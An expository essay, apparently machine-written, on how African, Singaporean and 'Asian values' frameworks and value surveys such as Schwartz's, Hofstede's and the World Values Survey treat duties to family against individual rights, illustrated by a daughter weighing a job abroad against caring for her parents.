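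Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher in South Africa, tried to state the moral core of *ubuntu*, a word for humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, best known from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), Metz proposed that acts are right insofar as they produce harmony and reduce discord. People are in harmony when they identify with one another, thinking of themselves as "we" and pursuing projects together, and also show solidarity by helping one another for the others' sake. Either can exist without the other, as when gang members identify with one another but lack solidarity, or when a donor helps strangers anonymously. Metz compared the combination to friendship.

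In later work, Metz emphasised the capacity for harmony rather than harmony itself. On this view, human beings have dignity because they can enter harmonious relationships, and torturing or enslaving them degrades that capacity. Individual rights therefore follow from a relational value. Critics have asked where this leaves people with very severe mental disabilities, who may be unable to befriend anyone. Metz's answer, which not everyone will accept, is that those who can only be befriended by others also have moral status, though a lesser one.

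The daughter who wires money home shows solidarity, in Metz's terms, but her sense of being part of a "we" weakens. His theory gives her a reason to come back for the Sunday meal, which a maintenance order could not. But the relationship he values must be mutual, so parents who use threats to keep her there are not in harmony with her either, even if she comes to every meal.

Of the three, Gyekye's view is closest to the Charter's text. The Charter's Article 4 begins "Human beings are inviolable", whatever they have achieved, and the duties appear only later. Judges have also used ubuntu in ways that Menkiti's critics would welcome. When South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), several judges appealed to ubuntu on behalf of convicted murderers, even though these people had gravely failed their communities.

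### Have governments used the duties as a pretext?

Many lawyers read Articles 27 to 29 with dismay, because duties to strengthen national solidarity and to avoid compromising the security of the state seem to give presidents an excuse to suppress critical newspapers. Makau Mutua, a Kenyan legal scholar, defended the duties in 1995 as an attempt to recover a precolonial bond between people and their communities, and thought critics had been too quick to assume that the duties would serve tyrants. Both sides were largely guessing at the time, since hardly anybody had yet relied on the articles, but there is now a record of their use.

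In *Media Rights Agenda v Nigeria* (1998), the African Commission dealt with a military government that had banned newspapers by decree. Several of the Charter's individual rights, such as the right to express opinions "within the law", contain wide exceptions that seem to let a state restrict them simply by legislating. The Commission rejected this reading. It used the article on duties, which critics had feared, to restrain governments, holding that the only legitimate grounds for limiting rights are those in Article 27(2) and that any limit must be strictly proportionate and necessary.

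Tanzania barred independent candidates from elections and defended the ban before the African Court as a protection for national solidarity. In *Mtikila v Tanzania* (2013), the judges found that the ban fell outside Article 27(2) and was in any case out of proportion to its aim. A year later, in *Konaté v Burkina Faso*, they ruled against Burkina Faso, which had imprisoned a journalist for defaming a prosecutor.

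Kenya's attempt is the most interesting because it applied the duties to a community. In 2017 the African Court accepted that conservation could in principle justify limits on Ogiek culture in the "common interest". But it held that a state must show, not merely assert, that this interest genuinely prompted the interference, and that the interference was necessary and proportionate. Kenya could not do so. It had conceded that the Ogiek were not solely responsible for the forest's decline, and reports written by or with the government attributed the decline mostly to other settlers, logging concessions and the government's own land grants. The charge that human rights favour the individual over the community fits this case badly. The state spoke for the larger community, while the Ogiek, the smaller community, relied on human rights. The only right that did not help them was the most individualist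 one in the case, the right to life.

So the pretext has mostly failed in court, but courts hear only the cases that somebody manages to bring, often years after the harm. Governments that jail their critics seldom need to cite a treaty first. Even after Kenya lost in court, the Ogiek are still waiting for it to carry out the judgment.

Governments have also successfully invoked community values where no judge blocked them. In 2015 the African Commission granted observer status to the Coalition of African Lesbians. The African Union's council of ministers told the Commission to take account of African values and withdraw the status, and the Commission did so in 2018. The ministers could do this without an article on individual duties because they assumed that governments know what African values are, and because the Commission depended on them for its budget and members.

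Governments have so far had very little scope to abuse the duty to maintain one's parents, partly because the Charter has no means of enforcing it. Only states are parties to the Charter, so nobody can bring a daughter before the African Court for neglecting her mother. A government could still use the duty as an excuse to spend less on old people, by arguing that their children are supposed to pay.

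## Singapore's Shared Values and the dispute over "Asian values"

Singapore enforces the duty to support one's parents through a commissioner, a tribunal and orders for monthly payments, whereas the African Charter only states it. Singapore also has an official list of national values, the Shared Values of 1991, which begins "Nation before community and society above self". In the 1990s its leaders became the best-known advocates of "Asian values", the claim that East and South-East Asian societies put the group before the individual and need not adopt Western standards of political liberty.

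### Why the government wanted a list

On 28 October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister, told the youth wing of the governing People's Action Party that Singaporeans were drifting from communitarianism towards individualism. According to Singapore's National Library Board, Goh blamed exposure to Western values and feared that the drift would weaken social cohesion and competitiveness, and so threaten economic growth and national survival. These are a government's reasons, and a mother who wants her daughter at home does not usually have economic growth in mind.

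President Wee Kim Wee proposed four values to Parliament in January 1989. A committee led by trade minister Lee Hsien Loong, son of founding prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, then consulted ethnic and religious groups and expanded the list to five. The committee left out democracy and meritocracy because it wanted the list to cover only the relation between the individual and society. The *White Paper on Shared Values* (Prime Minister's Office, 1991) went to Parliament on 2 January, and members passed an amended version after two days of debate.

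| President's proposal, January 1989 | White Paper, 2 January 1991 | Parliament's version, 15 January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Society above self | Nation before community and society above self | Nation before community and society above self |
| Family as the basic building block of society | Family as the basic unit of society | Family as the basic unit of society |
| (nothing) | Regard and community support for the individual | Community support and respect for the individual |
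| Consensus instead of contention | Consensus instead of contention | Consensus, not conflict |
| Racial and religious tolerance and harmony | Racial and religious harmony | Racial and religious harmony |

The committee thus added both the precedence of nation over community and the only item about the individual. Some members of Parliament still thought the list put too much weight on the nation. They worried that people would feel unappreciated and that a loss of creativity would hurt the country's competitiveness, so even their argument for the individual was partly about national success. Parliament responded by changing "regard" to "respect". It also replaced "contention" with "conflict" because members feared that the original word would discourage dissent.

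The White Paper also assured readers that individuals have rights which others should respect and "not lightly" encroach upon. This assurance is weak because it allows encroachment for a weighty reason and the list of values creates no body to judge that reason, whereas the African Court judged Kenya's.

Minorities worried instead that "society above self" meant the Confucianism of the Chinese majority, who made up about 76 per cent of Singaporeans. Lee Hsien Loong denied this in 1989. Hinduism Today's *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (1989) reported his position that the ideology was not Confucianism by another name and that its values were compatible with all the major cultures in Singapore. The committee's consultations and the item on racial and religious harmony were meant to ensure that compatibility. But "nation before community" bars every community, including minorities,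 from pursuing its interests to the nation's detriment, and the government judges what the nation's interests are.

The philosopher of education Charlene Tan (2012), arguing from within the Confucian tradition, criticises the White Paper for treating individual rights and interests as opposed to the national interest. Tan defends a reading of Confucianism in which human beings have equal dignity and worth, and rights that go with them. If that reading is correct, the government could have drawn more protection for individuals from Confucianism than it did.

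### What the ranking decides

The list sets two priorities, nation over community and society over self. "Community" here mainly means a racial or religious community. The family has its own item but is not ranked above or below anything, so the list does not settle whether a daughter should put her family before herself, or what she should do when her duties to family and country conflict. For example, her parents may urge her to take a job abroad while the government that paid for her schooling wants her to stay.

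The official explanation of the family item goes further than the item's wording. According to the National Library Board's summary, Singaporeans should not shun the care of the aged or uncritically adopt "alternative lifestyles" such as single parenthood. The state is therefore promoting a particular form of family. On this account, an unmarried mother and her son's household weakens the family even if they look after each other devotedly.

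Parliament did not make the values legally enforceable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Sets Values as Moral Anchor* reported at the time. People had suggested putting them in the constitution, setting them to music and casting them in concrete as a monument. The government decided to promote them through schools, with help from parents. When a member of Parliament asked in 2012 what standing the values still had, the acting minister Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, pointed to the school curriculum and the work of civic groups, according to the Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth's *The relevance of our shared values*.

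Singapore decides case by case, through ordinary laws, whose interests come first. It conscripts young men whether or not their families can spare them. Since 1989 it has also set ethnic quotas for each block and neighbourhood of the public housing where most Singaporeans live. A Malay woman who wants to buy a flat in her parents' block may find that the Malay quota is full, although the same housing authority offers grants to people who live near their parents. The policy of mixing the races then takes priority over both her family's and her community's wish to live together.

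### A parent's claim for maintenance

In May 1994 Walter Woon, a law professor and nominated member of Parliament, proposed a bill to let needy parents claim support from their children. According to *Maintenance of Parents Act*, an explainer by the Singaporean youth group MAJU, sceptics thought that children raised on Confucian values would support their parents anyway, and that a legal duty would crowd out the moral one. Woon replied that the bill aimed to help the minority of parents whose children could support them but would not, and did not try to enforce filial piety. Parliament passed it on 2 November 1995, and it came into force the following June.

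Suppose the eldest daughter's mother is 68, lives in Singapore and cannot pay for food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The *Maintenance of Parents Act 1995* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995) requires her to take her claim first to the Commissioner for the Maintenance of Parents, who can refer her to public agencies for help and bring her and her children together for conciliation. These meetings are private, and lawyers may not represent either side. If they do not settle, she can apply to the Tribunal for the Maintenance of Parents, which sends them to a mediator before it hears the case.

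The Tribunal may order the daughter to pay only if it considers this just and equitable, the mother is unable to support herself despite her own efforts, and the daughter has money left after meeting her own needs and those of her husband and children. The Tribunal also considers how the mother spent her savings. It can divide the payments among several children, and a daughter who faces a claim can bring her siblings into the case.

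The priority rule is surprising for a country that teaches "society above self". The daughter's own needs and those of her husband and children come first, and the parent has a claim on what remains. The duty covers only money. The Act gives the mother no right to visits, obedience or her daughter's presence in Singapore, and a larger salary abroad would make an order easier to justify. The mother also holds the right as an individual, against her children as individuals, and the family as a body cannot bring a claim. A normative individualist could defend nearly every section of the Act.

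Such laws also exist outside Asia. Germany, France and some American states oblige adult children to support needy parents. In 2012 a Pennsylvania court held a son liable for about $93,000 of his mother's nursing home bill.

### How often parents use the Act

In roughly its first dozen years, the Tribunal received 1,411 applications and made 1,047 orders, according to the National Library Board's *Maintenance of Parents Act*. Conciliation became compulsory in March 2011, and much of the work moved to the Commissioner. IPS Commons' *Managing the Challenges of an Ageing Society* reports that applications to the Tribunal fell from 199 in 2009 to 55 in 2014, while the Commissioner's cases rose from 17 to 213.

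The Commissioner's caseload also fell later, from 143 cases in 2019 to 98 in 2020 and 76 in the first nine months of 2021, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *Data On The Number Of Cases Lodged With The Commissioner*. Of these 317 cases, 289 ended without going to the Tribunal. In 2022, just over 100 parents sought maintenance, in a country with well over half a million residents aged 65 or older.

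The small numbers could mean that nearly all children supported their parents willingly, or that neglected parents were ashamed to complain. Seedly's *Number of seniors going to the authorities to seek maintenance from kids*, which reproduces a Straits Times report, includes two explanations. The ministry thought older people had become better prepared for retirement and received more state help. Social workers thought parents turned to the Commissioner as a last resort, because they feared losing face and damaging what was left of the relationship.

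Half of the applicants in 2020 were divorced. A 74-year-old man who admitted abandoning his family obtained a total of $450 a month from his five children, but they were not ready to forgive him or see him again. The money did not restore the shared family life he had lost more than twenty years earlier.

### Children whom a parent had abused

REACH, the government's public feedback unit, reported in its *Public Consultation on the Amendments to the Maintenance of Parents Act* that about a quarter of the Commissioner's cases and a third of the Tribunal's involved people who alleged that the parent seeking maintenance had abused, neglected or abandoned them. The Act already let the Tribunal dismiss or reduce such a claim, but the child had to prove the mistreatment and often had to face the parent first. One woman, whom REACH calls Betty, had left home at 17 because her mother and her mother's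 partner abused her. She wrote that the claim had brought her to the brink of a breakdown, and then she agreed in mediation to pay.

Under the *Maintenance of Parents (Amendment) Act 2023* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2023), in force since 1 July 2024, a parent with an official record of mistreating a child needs the Tribunal's permission before conciliation can go ahead. The parent must have a good arguable case that the mistreatment did not happen, or that it would be just and equitable for the child to pay in spite of it. The Tribunal normally decides this without telling the child about the request. But a child whose mistreatment was never officially recorded must still answer the claim and carry the burden of proof.

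The working group behind the changes had also wanted to let the Commissioner claim on behalf of destitute parents without their consent. Some parents in welfare homes refuse to claim because they still hope to see their children. The group dropped the idea after a third of more than 1,000 survey respondents said the parent's wishes should prevail and focus groups raised concerns about distressing the parents. The Commissioner may now invite the children to conciliation without waiting for a claim. The state pays for the welfare homes, so it had a financial reason to override these parents. Its choice to respect their autonomy is hard to reconcile with the idea that Singapore simply ranks the individual last.

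In *Speech by Mr Eric Chua*, which supported the amendments, the parliamentary secretary cited a 2019 survey in which 96 per cent of respondents aged 15 to 64 accepted a duty to care for their parents "regardless of their qualities and faults". The amendments Parliament passed that day made a parent's faults matter more. The survey and the amendments probably don't conflict, since most respondents would have been thinking of their own parents, not Betty's. But the contrast suggests that a nearly unanimous survey answer can leave out conditions that people would insist on in a hard case.

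### The Bangkok Declaration, Lee and Sen

Between the White Paper and the Maintenance of Parents Act, "Asian values" became the subject of an international dispute. Representatives of Asian states met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993 to prepare for a world conference on human rights. The Independent reported that 49 countries attended, including Iraq, Syria, China and Burma. The representatives adopted the Bangkok Declaration, which HURIGHTS OSAKA reproduces as *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993).

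Writers often cite the Declaration as the charter of Asian values, but its argument is mainly about states. In the copy from Hong Kong Government House (1993), the governments stress that human rights are universal and deny that any violation can be justified. They also ask readers to consider "national and regional particularities" and historical and cultural differences, and affirm every country's right to determine its own political system. These passages give governments an answer to foreigners who attach human rights conditions to aid and trade, but they don't give parents authority over their children.

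Asian non-governmental organisations had rejected that answer in a statement released before the governments' text. According to Green Left's *Human rights*, they denied that international solidarity with human rights campaigns in Asia encroached on national sovereignty. Asians therefore disputed the governments' account of Asia from the outset.

Lee Kuan Yew put more emphasis on the family. In *Culture Is Destiny*, a 1994 interview with Fareed Zakaria in Foreign Affairs, he said that people in Eastern societies see the individual as existing within a family, and the family within a wider society. He thought governments should not try to provide what families provide best. He traced American crime, drug use and vagrancy to an expansion of individual rights at the expense of social order. But he doubted that there was a single Asian model. In another interview, republished in Noema's *The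 Sage of Singapore*, he said that "the primacy of group interests over individual interests" had supported the effort needed to develop quickly.

These remarks support different conclusions. One is a claim about persons, that they grow up in families and owe them a good deal. Charles Malik could have endorsed it while defending individuals against the state. Another is the practical claim that putting the group first helps an economy catch up. This leaves open whether people should still put the group first once they have caught up, and much of the benefit went to individuals as flats, schooling and longer lives.

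Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader who later became president, replied in the same journal with *Is Culture Destiny* (Kim, 1994). He took Lee to be implying that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asia. He pointed to the ancient Confucian thinker Mencius, who taught that the people matter more than the ruler and may remove a bad one. He also found it odd that Lee wanted governments to leave families alone, given how closely Singapore's government controlled its citizens' conduct.

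The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the broadest reply in "Human Rights and Asian Values" (1997). Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's people, and Sen saw no set of values that united them and set them apart from everyone else. The emperor Ashoka had edicts on religious tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC. Akbar, the Muslim ruler of much of India, defended freedom of worship in the 1590s, shortly before the Inquisition had Giordano Bruno burned for heresy in Rome. Both continents also had thinkers who favoured control over freedom, including Kautilya, who advised Indian kings on how to control their subjects, and Europeans who defended slavery.

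Sen concluded from this that anyone can make Asian traditions look authoritarian or liberal by choosing which texts to cite, and that rulers had chosen the parts that suited them. Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even when it gives offence. Sen also rejected the argument that authoritarian rule speeds economic growth. He found no general evidence for it, and cited Botswana as a democracy that had grown very fast.

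Sen's reply refutes the "Asian values" slogan. It is less relevant to the daughter's case because most of his examples concern what rulers may do to their subjects. Someone could accept all of them and still believe that Korean or Singaporean parents may rightly expect more from their children than Danish parents do.

### A defence that does not need authoritarian rule

Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who taught in Singapore in the early 1990s, defends something close to that belief. He starts from the widespread view in East Asia that children have a profound duty to care for elderly parents, which only exceptional circumstances can cancel. If they do, parents have a right to that care, and governments should create the conditions for children to provide it. Governments might pass a maintenance law, as Singapore did, or offer tax relief and housing benefits that make it easier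 to care for a parent at home. Voters can choose any of these policies in free elections, so the argument does not require a ruling party to decide for them.

Bell also used communitarian arguments to criticise the Singapore government. In "A Communitarian Critique of Authoritarianism" (1997), he argued that when a government ruins its opponents through lawsuits and other penalties, prudent people stop joining associations and speaking up for others, and retreat into private concerns. Authoritarian rule would then produce the self-centredness that Goh had blamed on the West. Bell's later book *The China Model* (2015) is more favourable to unelected leaders, but his case for filial duties does not depend on it.

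The case of a daughter who does not share the majority's view remains difficult. The fact that most of her neighbours accept a duty does not by itself show that the law may impose it on her. Bell can answer that democracies make people pay taxes for purposes they dislike. But a tax to fund old-age pensions spreads the cost across everyone with the means to pay, whereas a filial duty falls on her because of who her parents are. The better answer is that her parents brought her up. That is true of most children but not of Betty, and Singapore's law now draws roughly this distinction.

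### Do East Asians put the group first?

An early survey seemed to support Lee. In 1994 David Hitchcock, a former American official, asked a small sample of officials, scholars and business people in East Asia and the United States which values mattered most to their societies. East Asians chose an orderly society and harmony far more often than Americans did, while Americans favoured personal freedom and individual rights. But freedom of expression and the accountability of officials were also among the East Asians' leading choices, and a sample of elites cannot represent the public.

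Larger samples give the thesis less support. Russell Dalton and Nhu-Ngoc Ong (2005) used the World Values Survey, which covers a thousand or more people in most countries, to compare public opinion in East Asia with that in Western democracies around the Pacific. They found no consistent deference to authority among East Asians. In the survey's 2010–2014 round, fewer than one in ten of 2,443 Japanese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing, compared with more than half of 2,232 Americans. Daphna Oyserman and colleagues (2002) pooled dozens of studies of individualism and collectivism and found that white Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, though they differed markedly from Chinese respondents.

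In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies what made their lives meaningful. Family came up in 49 per cent of answers in the United States, 29 per cent in Singapore, 26 per cent in Japan, 16 per cent in South Korea and 15 per cent in Taiwan. The question was open-ended and many South Koreans named only one thing, so these figures do not prove that Koreans care less about their families, but they do count against the view that Americans no longer value theirs.

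South Korea's official social survey, which now covers about 36,000 people, includes a question about who should look after elderly parents. The share who said the family should fell from about 90 per cent in 1998 to below 20 per cent in 2022, and was still below 20 per cent in 2024. Most respondents now want family, government and society to share the task, an option that the 1998 survey did not offer. Koreans' views on who should provide this care changed within a single generation and under a democratic government, though this does not necessarily mean that they love their parents less.

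The Asian Barometer, a regional survey programme, separately measures two attitudes that the slogan combines. Respondents are asked whether they agree that people should put their own interests second for the sake of the family. They are also asked about a statement that compares government leaders to the head of a family, whose decisions everyone should follow. Large majorities in most places agree with the statement about the family. Most Japanese respondents disagree with the one about leaders, while most respondents in China and Vietnam agree with it, though people in one-party states may be careful about what they tell an interviewer.

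The White Paper also reasoned from the household to the state when it praised government by honourable men, whom the people trust and respect, over the Western habit of suspecting those in power. But children can know their parents' faults better than citizens usually know a minister's, and parents usually have no other household to favour. Strong families can also work against the state. Lee Kuan Yew complained that Confucian communitarianism on the Chinese mainland had degenerated into nepotism and "a system of family linkages". In Singapore, an official can be imprisoned for steering a contract to a cousin, even though he may be putting family before self.

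## Surveys that measure basic values and moral concerns

The people who drew up charters and official lists decided for themselves which values to include. Psychologists who study values ask ordinary people instead, nearly always one at a time and usually about themselves. So the fourth claim in the charge, that researchers never ask the family as a body, is true of almost every questionnaire they use. But whether the answers favour the individual still depends on what people reply and, to a surprising extent, on which questions the psychologists thought to ask.

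### Schwartz's ten values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, devised one of the most widely used theories of values. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles "in the life of a person or other social entity". A family could hold values under that definition, but his original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, measures only the values of individuals. Each respondent rates 56 items, such as "social justice" and "an exciting life", as guiding principles in "my life", on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

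Schwartz derived his ten values from three requirements that every society must meet, so his theory includes the needs of groups as well as those of individuals. People have bodily needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive and function. Conformity, for example, helps meet the second and third requirements, because a group whose members act on every impulse will soon break up. Self-direction reflects people's need for mastery and the independence they require in dealing with others.

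| Value | Central goal | Whose interests it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | One's own |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | One's own |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | One's own |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | One's own |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | One's own |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Other people's, on the boundary |
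| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Other people's |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Other people's |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is often in contact | Other people's |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Other people's, on the boundary |

The division in the last column follows Schwartz (2022), who puts security and universalism on the boundary because they also govern how people pursue their own interests. Half of the values listed concern other people, so the list does not fit the claim that such lists name only the individual's own good.

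The ten values form a circle in the order of the table, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and people can easily pursue them together, as when somebody seeks both success and status. Values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz gives the example of a person intent on success, who is likely to neglect people who need help, which is roughly the daughter's predicament. He summarises the circle in two contrasts, with power and achievement opposite benevolence and universalism, and self-direction and stimulation opposite security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism belongs partly with achievement and partly with stimulation.

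Schwartz tested the circle with statistical maps, on which two items lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. In 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly of teachers and students, the contrast between openness and conservation appeared in 96 and the other contrast in 94. Only ten samples matched the exact order of the ten values perfectly. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* (Knoppen, 2009) reports that researchers had trouble telling the ten values apart in early tests with a stricter technique, confirmatory factor analysis. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide as finely as they need, and he and his colleagues later divided it into 19 narrower values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022) found these 19 in the predicted order, although the questionnaire measured only 15 of them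 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

### Where the family appears

None of Schwartz's ten values is called family. The item "family security" counts towards security, together with national security and social order. "Honouring parents and elders" counts towards conformity, alongside politeness and obedience. Benevolence includes care for parents, partners and children, but also loyalty to friends and colleagues, because Schwartz defines it by frequent contact rather than kinship. Respondents' ratings broadly supported this sorting. Family security appeared among the security items in about 80 per cent of the 97 samples, and honouring parents appeared among the conformity items in 93 per cent.

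The theory therefore allows four motives for the daughter who stays at home. She may love her parents, fear their disapproval, respect the custom that eldest daughters stay, or want the household to be safe. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that benevolence moves people from within, whereas conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. A neighbour watching two daughters nurse their mothers cannot see this difference, but a questionnaire might detect it.

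The drawback is that there is no score for family. In the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey, the word "family" appears once, in an item about following inherited customs. A woman who would give up anything for her children and a woman who would do the same for her friends could get the same benevolence score. Frequent contact is also an odd test of family feeling, since a daughter who moves abroad will see her new colleagues every day and her mother perhaps twice a year.

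Schwartz looked for values that his survey had missed. Researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered locally, and these fell within the existing regions of the map. But the map groups items by motive, so an item about devotion to one's kin would probably fall near items about other kinds of devotion, whoever benefited from them. This test therefore could not show whether people treat the family as a distinct object of value.

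### One respondent's scores

Some people find the abstract items of the original survey hard to rate, so Schwartz wrote a second questionnaire of short portraits of people. One portrait describes a woman who likes thinking up new ideas and doing things in her own way. Respondents choose one of six answers to say how much each person is like them. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, recommended 21 portraits for the European Social Survey, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

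Suppose the eldest daughter fills it in, with answers scored from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Her 21 answers add up to 84, so her personal mean is 84 ÷ 21 = 4.0.

| Value | Her answers | Average | Average minus 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Security | 4, 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Achievement | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
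| Universalism | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Conformity | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3, 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Hedonism | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Stimulation | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Power | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Her brother also averages 5.5 for benevolence, but he gives high marks to nearly everything. His personal mean is 5.0, so his adjusted score for benevolence is only +0.5, while his average of 6 for achievement becomes +1.0. The two look equally devoted to the people close to them if we compare only their raw benevolence scores. The adjusted scores show that she ranks benevolence above every other value, while he ranks it below achievement.

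Subtracting the mean never changes the order of one person's values, but it matters when researchers compare people who use the scale differently. Schwartz argues that they should compare relative priorities because most actions serve some values at the expense of others, and this trade-off guides what people do. After this adjustment, nobody can score above average on every value. If the brother cares more than most people about success, his parents and his friends, the adjusted scores won't show it.

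The daughter's +1.5 for benevolence also doesn't mean that benevolence overrides her other values. Her scores for self-direction and achievement both favour taking the job, and the method has no rule for weighing those two values against benevolence. The portraits omit the situation by design. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) notes that people's priorities at work or with their family may differ from their general ones, and that researchers can change the instructions to measure priorities in those settings. Few large surveys do this, so most of their results show what people care about in general, which may not match how they would respond to a particular job offer.

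### The order that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, investigated whether people in different countries rank the ten values in the same order. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and checked the results against data from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence ranked first on average in all three sets. Self-direction and universalism were next, and power was last. The correlation between one nation's ratings and the average of the others was typically about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

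People asked about their own lives rated the welfare of those around them highest, which counts against the view that they would put themselves first. The view that independence is a Western preference faces nearly as much difficulty, because self-direction ranked above tradition and conformity in the average of each set.

The main exception was in Africa. The average respondent in every black African sample ranked conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African respondents had grown up in households that averaged more than ten people, often with several generations and the children of different mothers. Schwartz and Bardi conjecture that these respondents valued conformity because households this large and crowded need firm rules. Some of the samples, including ones from Nigeria and Uganda, also produced less reliable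 data. If the conjecture is right, anyone who looked only at benevolence would underestimate how much the family mattered to these respondents, because their attachment to it would show up partly as obedience.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared order of values by what societies need to teach. They argue that groups in which close relations break down do not last, so parents teach helpfulness and loyalty early and often. This explanation is partly consistent with the idea that people may simply praise what their society tells them to praise. To counter the suspicion that respondents were flattering themselves, Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who are keen to look good do not rate values differently from others. They also cite studies from 19 countries that link value ratings to behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, though the behaviours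 they list do not include looking after an elderly parent.

Because the order is shared, a single country's ratings need to be compared with the international norm. American students at five universities rated benevolence highest, but so did students from all 54 nations on average. The Americans stood out by rating achievement 1.7 standard deviations above the norm and universalism 1.7 below it. They also gave self-direction less weight than the norm and conformity slightly more. This profile does not fit the usual picture of American individualism. The students cared about success and about people close to them, and comparatively little about strangers. In the same study, teachers in Singapore rated security, conformity and tradition far above the norm, but gave benevolence only average importance.

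### National averages and single citizens

To compare whole cultures, Schwartz uses a set of dimensions separate from the ten values. One of these dimensions runs from embeddedness to autonomy. In a culture high in embeddedness, people are supposed to find meaning through their relationships and by sharing their group's way of life, and social order, obedience, respect for tradition and family security all rank high. In a culture high in autonomy, people are supposed to find meaning in their own ideas and feelings.

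He needs separate dimensions because values that oppose each other within a country can go together across countries. His example is authority and humility. Within one country, people who prize authority tend to care little for humility. But countries with a high average rating for authority also tend to have a high average rating for humility, because a steep hierarchy needs both people who give orders and people who accept their place. A dimension that describes how citizens differ may therefore misdescribe how countries differ, and vice versa.

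Inferring one citizen's values from the national average is also risky. Suppose that two countries' averages for conformity differ by half a point, and that scores within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Psychologists would call this a medium-sized difference. Yet a person picked at random from the higher-scoring country would outscore a person picked at random from the other only about 64 times in 100, and nationality would account for about 6 per cent of the variation among people in the two countries. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found in 2011 that real value ratings also vary far more within countries than between them.

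A country's average score may also describe very few of its people. A country can score in the middle on tradition because most people are moderate about it, or because half are devout and half have stopped practising their religion. Disputes between parents and children will be quite different in these two cases.

### Hofstede's index and the World Values Survey

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on individualism using more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM employees had completed around 1968 and 1972. He eventually scored 53 countries and regions. The United States received the highest score, 91, and Guatemala received 6. Hofstede based the scores on how important employees considered 14 features of an ideal job. Countries scored as individualist if employees stressed personal time, freedom and challenge, and as collectivist if they stressed training, good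 physical conditions and the use of their skills.

None of the 14 features was a duty to relatives. The item on personal time described a job that left enough time for one's "personal or family life", so employees who wanted time with their children raised their country's score for individualism. The index may well reflect real differences between societies, since it correlates with national wealth and much else, but the American score of 91 does not measure indifference to the family.

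Schwartz objects that the index distinguishes countries but not individuals, and that most of Hofstede's items concern work. Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, argued in 2002 that the staff of one American company, IBM, cannot represent whole nations, and pointed out that some of the national samples were very small. Hofstede replied that he needed matched groups, not representative ones. IBM's employees did similar jobs for the same firm, so the remaining differences between the national groups probably came from nationality. This is a reasonable defence of comparing countries, but it does not show that job preferences measure how people value family.

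The World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run since 1981, asks people directly how important family is in their lives. In most countries more than 80 per cent of respondents call it "very important". They don't have to choose between family, work and friends, because they may call all three very important. A more demanding question in the 2017–2022 round is whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

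The survey also has a short test by its long-time director, Ronald Inglehart, in which people choose the most important aims for their country from a list that includes fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Schwartz doubts that such choices reveal personal values. When other researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people the test classed as materialists changed substantially. In Israel, the respondents most attached to security and tradition were the keenest on giving people more say in government. Schwartz thinks this was because they opposed the government of the day.

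In a 2002 meta-analysis of 83 studies, Daphna Oyserman and colleagues treated individualism and collectivism as two separate tendencies, so one person could be high in both. White Americans scored higher on individualism and lower on collectivism than other groups overall. But they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans.

Many of the studies in this meta-analysis used students, which weakens its evidence. In the same year, Steven Heine and colleagues raised a subtler problem, that people judge themselves against those around them. A Japanese student who says she is fairly dutiful may be comparing herself with very dutiful classmates, while an American who gives the same answer may be comparing herself with less dutiful ones. If so, questionnaires can hide a real difference between countries. This objection weakens both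 Oyserman's challenge to the stereotype and any questionnaire study that seems to confirm it.

### Family among the motives people report

In *Family Matters*, Ko, Pick and colleagues separated the family from other close relationships. They studied motives that address problems human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as staying safe, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a partner, keeping one and caring for relatives. In 27 countries, 7,296 people with an average age of 24 rated statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me." In every country, participants rated keeping a partner and caring for family above finding a new partner.

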